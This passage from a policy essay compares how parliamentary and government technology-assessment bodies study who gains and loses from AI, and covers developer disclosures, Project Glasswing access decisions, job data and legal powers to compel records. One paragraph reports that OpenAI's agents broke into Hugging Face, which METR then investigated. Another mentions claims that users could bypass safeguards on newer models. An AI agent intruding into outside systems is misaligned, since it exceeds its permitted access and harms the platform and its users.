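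POST's fuller note, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (Money-Kyrle and Harris, 2025), covers how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, says the note drew on two of its findings. A survey of 5,000 workers found that AI had made work more intense, and regions that were readier for AI saw more new jobs when employers automated. These findings suggest that places already doing well gain jobs, while many of the people who keep their jobs work harder, an effect that a count of jobs would miss.

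IFOW was also an outside reviewer of the note. It declared this openly, and in a small field most people able to review such a note will have written some of its sources. But reviewers are poorly placed to notice weaknesses in their own research, so POST could add a reviewer whom the note does not cite.

The most careful discussion of workers comes from Austria. The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences advises the Austrian parliament. In May 2026 it published *KI und Arbeitsmarkt*, a six-page paper by Philipp Frey and Bettina-Johanna Krings, who both work at the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB.

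Assessment offices have identified several groups of workers who could lose from AI. Beginners are at risk because entry-level jobs mostly require knowledge that people can learn from books, which AI systems handle well. Women are at risk because they more often work in administration and other exposed office jobs. Skilled staff in finance, law and information technology are also exposed, though earlier automation mostly spared them. Even people who keep their jobs may be worse off, because employers can monitor them more closely and they have less bargaining power. AI takes over the routine tasks, so they spend more of their day on difficult ones and on checking and correcting the system.

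ITA also describes a gradual loss of the skills needed to supervise AI. People acquire the necessary judgment and experience in junior jobs. If employers use AI to save on junior staff, or if juniors let the system do their thinking, fewer people will be able to supervise it later. Experienced staff can lose skills too. ITA cites a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, in which doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. If the finding holds, some of the losers are patients, whom an analyst studying the labour market could easily overlook.

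ITA warns against blaming AI for all of the recent layoffs at technology companies, because those companies had hired heavily for years and the economy was weak. It also points out that studies of what AI could do tend to underestimate how hard it is to introduce. These cautions are sensible, but ITA gives no estimate for any group, and its main forecast rests on a weak argument. It expects job losses in the near future because the studies that predict no net loss assume faster economic growth, which has not appeared. That growth could still arrive late. ITA also cites a 2025 report in which about 95% of the organisations examined had no measurable return from generative AI. If that were still true, it would be odd for AI to make many workers unnecessary. Employers might cut jobs in the hope of savings, but those losses might not last, and ITA mentions some employers that had to rehire people.

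ITA comes closest to the question of ownership when it discusses a 2026 policy paper in which OpenAI raised the possibility of higher levies on capital, a public wealth fund to spread the gains from automation, and shorter working hours on full pay. These ideas make sense only if much of the gain would otherwise go to owners. ITA treats them as support for a stronger welfare state, but it does not estimate the gain or say who the owners are. Elsewhere in its own paper, ITA warns that technology companies' contributions to the debate also serve their business strategies.

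### GAO on risks and on rivals

In the United States, a request from two Democratic senators shaped what GAO studied. *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) reports that Markey and Gary Peters asked for a detailed assessment of generative AI's potential harms and how to reduce them. GAO worked on it from November 2023 to April 2025. Because the senators asked about harms, the assessment was unlikely to cover profits.

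GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that generative AI might greatly raise productivity, but that its benefits and risks are "unknown or unclear". Akin's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the five risks to people that GAO highlighted: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO also mentions that generative AI may displace workers, but job loss is not among the five risks, and none of the policy options in GAO's summary addresses displacement. The options for human effects are to keep current policy, encourage developers to use existing risk-management frameworks, or share good practice and set standards.

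GAO could have analyzed all five risks by group. A biased hiring system, for example, hurts some applicants and helps others who would not otherwise have got the job. GAO's summary instead describes effects on people, society and culture in general, partly because developers do not disclose some important technical information and the technology was changing quickly. But GAO would not have needed that information to find out which applicants a hiring system turns away, since employers have those records.

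GAO uses the same main title for many of its AI reports, so they are easy to confuse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in July, covers the government's own use of AI, which nearly doubled at 11 agencies, from 571 applications in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published in March, covers gaps in the privacy guidance that OMB gives to agencies.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) considers winners and losers among countries. It offers a framework for judging how well the United States develops and uses AI compared with other nations. Analysts first choose an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards. They then pick indicators from four areas (science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy), analyse the data and develop policy options. GAO says analysts could also compare the United States with its own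 past.

The four steps are clear, and analysts could use something like them to compare groups of people. But the framework is meant to improve a nation's position, and a nation can rise in the ranking while most of its people gain nothing. GAO mentions job dislocation as a risk the country needs to consider in order to be competitive, which makes lost jobs an obstacle to a national gain. GAO has not yet ranked anyone, but MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agency is already working on a second phase.

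### Who controls the most capable systems

The Norwegian Board of Technology worked with Norway's national human rights institution on *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (2025). Its four scenarios are set in 2030, with machines that surpass human capabilities, and differ in who controls the machines: companies, states, global institutions, or "everyone (and no one)".

This is the last of the five steps in an assessment, since the technology stays the same and the policy changes. If companies are in control, people's rights depend on contracts and the market, because only states have a legal duty to guarantee human rights. A small country might also depend on services it cannot inspect or regulate. If states are in control, a government could become too strong for courts, newspapers or an opposition to restrain. The Norwegian Board of Technology does not choose among the four, but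 it thinks that countries cannot regulate such systems alone and that cooperation is becoming more important.

Scenarios can't show how likely any of this is, and these were not meant to. They also give little detail on which people in Norway would gain or lose under each arrangement. A person living on a disability benefit and a shareholder in an AI developer both appear as citizens with rights. But the comparison is useful to a legislator because it shows that who benefits depends on who is in charge, which a study of occupations exposed to AI cannot show. An analyst could add a table to each of the four scenarios showing how different groups would fare.

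### The reports compared

The table compares these reports with the five steps. The two POST documents share a row, and the last row covers a report from outside the parliamentary offices.

| Report | Groups | Baseline and adoption | Gains and losses | Policies | Profits and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPTA, 2023 | Workers, people without digital skills | Left to the national chapters | Tasks lost, new jobs, no amounts | Training and regulation | A handful of companies own the systems |
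| POST, 2024 and 2025 | Women in clerical work, regions | Pace of adoption uncertain | Jobs by region, more intense work | Questions for Parliament | Not among the questions |
| GAO, 2025 | Mostly people in general | Current policy is one option | Five risks, no amounts | Frameworks and standards | Not among the five risks |
| Norwegian Board of Technology, 2025 | Citizens, states, companies | Assumes superintelligence by 2030 | Rights and power, not income | Four kinds of control compared | Control, but not profits |
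| ITA, 2026 | Beginners, women, skilled office staff, remaining staff | Both discussed, neither estimated | Direction only | Several listed, not compared | Cites OpenAI's ideas on taxing capital |
| GAO, 2026 | Countries | Other countries, or the past | Method for ranking | Options to improve competitiveness | Investment is a factor in competitiveness |
| NESC's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) | Women, the young, the old, rural and poorer households, small firms, poorer countries | Adoption figures by age and size of firm | Some figures, mostly on use | Five priority areas | Power concentrated in few companies and countries |

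Each office does some of the steps well, but none does all five. ITA has the best account of the groups and the baseline, while only the Norwegians work through a set of alternatives. Most of the missing work is in the fourth column. An office that combined ITA's groups with the Norwegian scenarios would still need data or a model to put amounts in the cells.

Comparing documents of such different lengths is a little unfair. ITA's paper is partly meant to persuade members of parliament to commission a longer study, and proposes one on how to combine training, redistribution, the welfare state, working time and public employment. If the parliament paid for that study, the researchers would have to do the last two steps properly.

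### Beyond jobs

The report in the last row comes from Ireland, which has no office in EPTA. The National Economic and Social Council (NESC) advises the Irish prime minister, and its members include employers, trade unions, farmers and community groups. NESC wrote that a few companies and countries control advanced AI development. This could let private firms steer the technology so that many people share the risks and few receive the benefits.

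NESC describes several forms of this concentration. People in richer countries use AI at about twice the rate of those in poorer ones, and developers serve speakers of the largest languages far better than speakers of smaller ones such as Irish. Within Ireland, 51.2% of large enterprises used AI in 2024, compared with 12% of small ones. Younger adults were almost nine times as likely to use it frequently as people aged 55 to 64. AI also needs data centres, which are unusually important in Ireland. Data centres of all kinds used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and other customers have to share the grid with them.

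NESC therefore covers several groups that the parliamentary offices mostly leave out, including old people and small firms. But nearly all its figures are about who uses AI, which is a poor guide to who benefits. A pensioner who never opens a chatbot may gain from a faster diagnosis, and a freelance illustrator may use AI every day because clients now pay half as much. A country whose people use a foreign system heavily also sends money abroad for it. NESC's discussion of concentration points to the owners but includes no figure for their profits.

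Economists at the International Monetary Fund took that further step in 2024, when they modelled AI adoption in the United Kingdom and counted returns on capital as well as wages. When AI mainly replaced the work of highly paid people, wages in the model became more equal, but wealth still became less equal, because the same people owned most of the capital and received most of the extra return. Looking at jobs alone would have suggested that inequality fell. The result depends on the model's assumptions, such as how well AI complements different occupations. A parliamentary office could vary these assumptions and publish the range of results.

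STOA raised the subject before either of them. Its 2020 study of the ethics of AI discussed the sharing of benefits, the concentration of power among elites, and effects on jobs. The study reviewed other people's arguments and predates ChatGPT, so it contains no estimates that would help a legislator now. A 2021 study for STOA on digital automation and the future of work concluded that technology was likely to affect the quality of jobs more than their number. The offices therefore already had work to draw on about power and working conditions, the subjects most often missing from later reports, before generative AI arrived.

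### Work under way

TAB has the most AI studies in progress or planned. They include work on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and a study covering culture, the media, the humanities and the social sciences. In July 2026 TAB was preparing to invite tenders from outside experts and planned to start the first projects before the end of the year.

The tenders are a good opportunity to study how money is distributed. For culture and the media, TAB could commission one expert to track how revenue is divided among AI developers, publishers and broadcasters, staff journalists and freelancers. The baseline needs particular care, since German newspapers were losing print readers long before generative AI. For AI agents, the groups are harder to name in advance, but an expert could at least compare an employer who buys an agent with a worker who brings one to the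 job, because the time saved may benefit the employer in the first case and the worker in the second.

TAB has studied unequal effects before. In a short study of hybrid work, it found that working partly from home often improved the balance between work and private life but also brought health risks and social inequalities. In another study, on software that analyses data about public employees, it recommended involving staff councils early. TAB was due to finish a study of AI in education in 2026, and it has one under way on AI in local electricity systems.

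The Rathenau Instituut has a project on whether convenience really serves people. This is a promising way to study who benefits from AI, because many AI products sell convenience. A customer can tell at once that an automated service is quicker, but cannot tell what happened to the person who used to provide it or what the company will charge once the alternatives are gone.

In South Korea, by contrast, the law requires the government to assess the effects of new technologies. The Framework Act on Science and Technology covers effects on the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, and the government included AI among the subjects in 2015. This legal duty protects the assessments from a legislature that would prefer not to request them. A separate law on AI, in force since January 2026, asks companies that provide high-impact systems to try to assess the effects on people's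 basic rights. But a company that checks whether its own system violates anyone's rights has no reason to publish how the profits are divided.

### Whether the reports changed anything

The clearest sign that anyone used one of these reports is Senator Markey's press release welcoming GAO's assessment within a week. The headline mentioned only the assessment's environmental half. Markey had introduced a bill on AI's environmental effects in February 2024, more than a year before GAO finished. The report supported a position he already held, which is normal and useful, but the press release is not evidence that GAO changed anyone's mind.

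The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records British ministers answering questions about AI and the future of the workforce in July 2026, at the last hearing of a House of Commons inquiry. POST had published its note on almost the same subject about eight months earlier. The committee may have drawn on it, but unions, companies and newspapers were also pressing the subject by then, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. In Austria, researchers drew up a plan in 2024 for an observatory to follow AI's effects on the labour market. ITA was still recommending the observatory in May 2026 as a potentially important milestone.

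Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed in June that GAO produce the missing numbers. The *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026* (2026) would give the agency a year to estimate how many people have lost jobs because of AI since November 2022, and how many have found jobs that AI created. GAO would have to break down both estimates by area, industry, occupation, sex and race, and report where federal data fall short. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

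The bill is more specific about groups than any of the reports in the table, and it would require GAO to choose a baseline before counting any job as lost to AI. It does not cover wages or profits. GAO would have to describe how AI had changed existing jobs but would not have to count the people affected, so a translator who kept working for half the pay would not appear in the totals.

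## The evidence that AI companies hold

To carry out Foushee's bill, GAO would have to know which employers had adopted AI, when, and for what work. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI, but only the developers have a running record of how much each customer uses it. Anyone assessing who gains from frontier AI would also need other evidence, much of it private.

| Evidence an assessor would need | Status | Where it is |
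|---|---|---|
| List prices and published usage limits | Public | Developers' websites |
| Negotiated discounts and free credits | Held by the companies | Developers' contracts |
| Who uses AI, and for what | Partly public | Developers publish summaries and keep the records |
| Who gets the strongest models first | Partly public | Developers name some recipients |
| Profits and ownership | Partly public | Anthropic has published accounts; OpenAI has yet to do so in full |
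| Computing capacity | Partly public | Total commitments are known; the division among customers is not |
| Hiring and pay by occupation | Public | National statistics |
| Hiring and pay at firms that adopted AI | Held by the companies | Employers' payrolls |

Employers hold the evidence in the last row, so even a developer that disclosed all its files could not say what had happened to its customers' staff.

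### What the developers publish

Anthropic regularly publishes the Economic Index, a report on how people use its models. Claude reads samples of conversations, after Anthropic has removed identifying details, and answers set questions about each one. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) introduced several of these questions, including whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use, and whether Claude succeeded. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample from a single week in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that this sample contained one million conversations and that people who had used Claude for longer got better results, so early users could pull further ahead.

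In June, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously. Work conversations that matched tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units in which developers measure text) as those that matched tasks from the worst-paid third. Conversations about well-paid kinds of work therefore use more computing power. But Anthropic can't see the user's job, and a junior clerk may be doing a manager's task.

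The June edition also included a survey, and Anthropic matched the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage. About 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Anthropic warns that the respondents do not represent the public. About 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions, which probably left out anyone who had lost a job and the Claude account that came with it.

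*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of its users, gives a very different picture. It used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from the year to mid-2025, without anyone reading them. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. Judging by first names, slightly more than half of the users were women. Anthropic's 12% comes from frequent users who chose to answer a survey, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that neither company's users can be taken to represent the public.

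The study left out ChatGPT's business subscriptions, which probably matter most for jobs. But its matching of about 130,000 users to employment records would be useful to an assessor. The researchers did this in a secure system that let them see only totals for groups of at least 100 people.

OpenAI also tests how well AI does paid work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The test is more credible because OpenAI published a result in which a competitor came first. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2, and models have improved considerably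 since. But the score measures only the finished work, not who keeps any savings from using AI.

The public knew little about developers' profits until Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, states that the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits, which go to the holders of ordinary shares. An assessor would therefore have to track control and profit separately.

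Anthropic's half-year revenue was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors.

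Much of what customers pay will go to the owners of data centres and chips. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which probably includes contracts that are not leases. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so it will have to keep publishing accounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's share sale is now expected next year.

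### What a company cannot show about itself

A developer can describe its own workforce better than any outsider. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and staff produced more code and closed more sales per person.

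This is useful and fairly candid, but a share can be misleading when a company is growing quickly. If a firm hires 30 juniors among 100 recruits one year and 50 among 250 the next, the junior share falls from 30% to 20% even though the firm hired more juniors. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since it can use its models before anyone else and has a commercial reason to show that they work.

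For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists also conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring. Less hiring harms people the companies never took on, and interviewing employers can't identify them. The sample also left out companies that had tried Claude and given it up.

Outsiders also see only the studies a company chooses to release. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025) reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, according to people familiar with the matter. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists behind the ChatGPT study, wrote when he left that the team felt a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and said it covered disruption as well as benefits.

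Anthropic has released some unwelcome forecasts. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, lets readers change how capable AI becomes and how widely it spreads. In the scenario with the fastest growth, society becomes far richer, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer. Publishing such a result is some evidence of good faith, though a company that expects regulation may also gain by looking responsible. Anthropic also decides when to publish. In mid-November, its Economic Index dashboard still showed an update from 26 June, although the company had released several stronger models since then.

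### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Who gets the strongest models first is part of the question of who benefits. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing programme rather than releasing it generally, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, but the announcement didn't name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

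Nearly everyone depends on a few operating systems and browsers, so it makes sense for the people who repair them to see the flaws before attackers do. Everyone who installs the repairs benefits, including those who are not partners. But partners also gained a private advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and any competitor without access had to use weaker models.

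The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, was surprisingly left out at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA did not have the model, although the National Security Agency did. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. CISA got access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

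European authorities also had to wait. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers had met to discuss what to do given that no European government had the model. At the end of April the European Commission still did not have it, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026), and the European Central Bank had received no briefing equivalent to the one Anthropic gave the Bank of England. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to receive the model.

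The US government also tried to influence who got access next. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120, and the White House objected on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* adds that officials feared a shortage of computing power would make the model less useful to the government. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that "compute is not a constraint". No outsider could settle the disagreement, because only Anthropic knew how it divided its computing power.

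Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion on 2 June, after working with the government. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely missed. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test favours large organisations and their suppliers. A hospital that serves 200,000 people would fail it, and would have to rely on the maker of its records system being included.

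Ten days later the government overrode the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary to warn that users could bypass the safeguards on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The next night the administration imposed export controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, so the company suspended both for everyone. The government first restored access for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and general access to Fable 5 returned at the end of June.

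Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold Claude through its marketplace, but it also competed with Anthropic for customers. An assessment panel that heard the same warning would want to know about all three relationships, even though Jassy's concern may have been sincere.

Outsiders could check Mythos Preview's capabilities. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly had the model in April. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model to beat the institute's small simulated company network. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

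Checking the selection was much harder, because Anthropic distributed the model through what Defense One calls "a non-public process". An assessor would want to see which organisations had asked for access, which ones Anthropic turned down, and why. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, which at least gives them all the same starting point. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

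### Jobs that nobody was hired for

Independent researchers start instead with employment data that don't record who uses AI. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the gap came from slower hiring. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

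About 800,000 of the missing jobs never existed. That figure is the gap between employment in April 2023 and the current level of the researchers' trend line, so a different line would give a different number. OTA's farm forecast shows how badly a trend from an unusual period can mislead.

The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and few offices had reorganised around it. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. These factors could explain how the decline began, with AI adding to it later. The researchers describe AI only as a possible cause. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The corporate backers are employers,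 so they have a stake in how people explain weak hiring, although that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

Revelio Labs' figure for call centres, a fall of 5.3% from the peak of December 2023, covers the whole world, so companies moving jobs from one country to another can't explain it. But Revelio Labs found only that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, and it could also have come from customers helping themselves on websites and apps that involve no frontier AI. The firm also relies heavily on online professional profiles, which probably cover call centre workers unevenly.

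Comparing workers at the same employer gives better evidence that AI is involved. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After allowing for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. But "exposed" describes what AI could do in an occupation, and an employer in the data may never have bought any AI.

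Official statistics also have gaps. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* finds that they poorly capture the jobs new technologies create, so an assessor who relied on them could miss gains as well as losses. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes the federal data relevant to AI at work and would be a sensible starting point for GAO.

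A stronger test would compare call centres that adopted a chatbot in early 2025 with similar ones that adopted it a year later. It would combine developers' records of the adoption dates with employers' payroll records. OpenAI has matched ChatGPT users to employment records, which suggests that researchers could link these data without reading anyone's conversations.

### Powers to make companies answer

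Neither side has much reason to link those records voluntarily, so an assessor might have to compel them to. Most existing legal powers were created for other purposes.

| Power | Who can use it | What it could obtain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena under the 1972 act | The Board, by majority vote | Testimony and documents | Still law, but no Board sits |
| Access to federal agencies' records | GAO | Agencies' own use of AI | In force |
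| Access to contractors' records | GAO | Records directly pertinent to a federal contract | In force |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Technical documents, safety tests, incident reports | In force, with Commission enforcement since August |
| EU Digital Services Act | The public | Number of users in the EU | In force |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | US Department of Labor | Layoffs and unfilled jobs due to AI | A bill, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

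The Board's power to subpoena was the broadest of these. The parties had equal numbers on the Board, so a majority needed at least one vote from each. This would have protected companies from a partisan search, but it would also have let either party shield a company it favoured.

GAO's powers over private firms are much narrower. In the 1970s, it sought to examine the costs of Merck, which sold medicines to the government at fixed prices. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court let GAO see the direct costs of those contracts but not the company's general spending on research, marketing and administration. By the same reasoning, GAO could probably examine an AI developer's records of work for the Pentagon, but not its profits from sales to law firms or its list of other customers.

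Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The number of business users is one of the criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, so the Commission has a reason to ask for it. But the act concerns safety and rights, and it doesn't require developers to disclose profits or effects on jobs. To comply with the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025.

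Withholding a model may also keep it out of a regulator's reach. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought that Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. If so, the Commission's powers are weakest in the months when only a few chosen organisations have a model.

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, and how many people they had hired or retrained. Counting unfilled positions is valuable because slower hiring accounts for much of the missing white-collar employment.

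The weakness is that each employer would decide what counts as "because of AI". New York State has tried something similar since March 2025, when it added a checkbox about automation to the form employers use to report mass layoffs. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs, but a company that ticks the box invites bad publicity and gains nothing. A law requiring employers to report when they adopted AI systems, and leaving researchers to compare the payrolls, would depend less on employers' honesty.

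### Insiders who talk to evaluators

An outside evaluator without legal powers needs a company's staff to explain what the company's records mean. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

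OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

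Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the messages that would settle it. The company may have had a good reason, since a firm with dangerous technology needs rules about what information leaves the building. But the effect on other staff is the same either way. An OpenAI employee who gets a call from an evaluator next month will know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about sensitive information, and that the company has not said publicly what they shared. The three researchers said they feared the episode had already discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

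A company's agreement with an evaluator could reduce the problem by listing which staff may speak to the evaluator, and about what. The evaluator could also ask for the right to hear from anyone at the company without a manager present. Either term would be easier to negotiate before an investigation than during one.

The law protects such conversations only in part. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but the list does not include independent non-profits. An economist at a developer who told a parliamentary office that one customer had used AI to replace 400 clerks would have no protection under it, because the loss of 400 jobs is neither a catastrophe as the law defines it nor a breach of the law.

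## Bodies that could assess AI's benefits and how they compare

If an economist at an AI developer knew that a customer had replaced 400 clerks, legal protection alone would not make that knowledge useful. A public body would also have to ask for the information, check it against the customer's payroll, and still have a budget when the results were ready. Seven bodies could do this work, in the United States or internationally. Some exist, others are only proposals, and OTA is still authorized by law but has no staff. They differ in six ways: who may ask for a study, whether the mandate covers distribution, whose interests the body represents, what company data it can get, how fast it works, and what protects it from closure.

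### Reviving OTA

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it, and the leaders of the two houses could then appoint a new Board. According to Duffany, the House included $6 million for OTA in its draft budget for fiscal 2020, but the Senate removed it. In the same Congress, Mark Takano, a Democratic representative from California, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties.

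Takano's bill had 51 cosponsors in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after that. The only Republican among them was Elise Stefanik, who backed the first version. Support among Democrats probably fell less than these numbers suggest, since 34 of them signed a letter in May 2025 asking for $6 million for OTA in fiscal 2026. The loss of Republican support is more serious, since Thom Tillis, who sponsored the Senate version twice, did not intend to do so again, according to his staff. In late 2025 Takano's office still planned to reintroduce the bill but had set no date, and a year later OTA still has no Board.

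Adjusted for inflation, the $6 million is about an eighth of OTA's last full budget. It would pay for an office of about 20 people at OTA's old cost per employee. European parliaments get useful work from offices of that size, but 20 people could not match OTA's old output.

If Congress only restored funding to the Office of Technology Assessment, the old rules would still apply. Only committee chairs, the Board and the director could start a study, and the office would have no duty to report effects on particular groups. Congress could add that duty with a single clause requiring analysts to report gains and losses by income, occupation and region. The strongest reason to revive the office is the Board's power to subpoena companies, which no other candidate body has.

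### GAO's science and technology team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. Between then and September 2025, the agency published close to 40 technology assessments, about six a year. Since November 2024 it has also reported on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said the team could now meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

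Senator Charles Grassley argued against this arrangement in the 1995 debate over OTA. He said GAO was an audit agency and only 4% of its staff had doctorates, compared with 58% at OTA. GAO has since hired specialists, so that comparison is out of date. He also objected that GAO had no equivalent of the Board, with equal numbers from each party, that supervised OTA's projects. GAO still has no such group, so the dispute over who will run it matters a great deal.

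Committees and their leaders request most of GAO's work, and one party can shape the question, as two Democratic senators did for the assessment of generative AI. OTA tended to seek joint requests from both parties, which might have broadened the question or prevented the study.

GAO is better suited to some of this work than OTA was. Its staff are used to checking official figures, and Representative Foushee's bill would have them count the jobs that AI has eliminated and created. But GAO can demand a private company's records only where a federal contract is involved, so for most employers it would have to rely on surveys and official statistics.

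### Designs that go beyond Congress's experts

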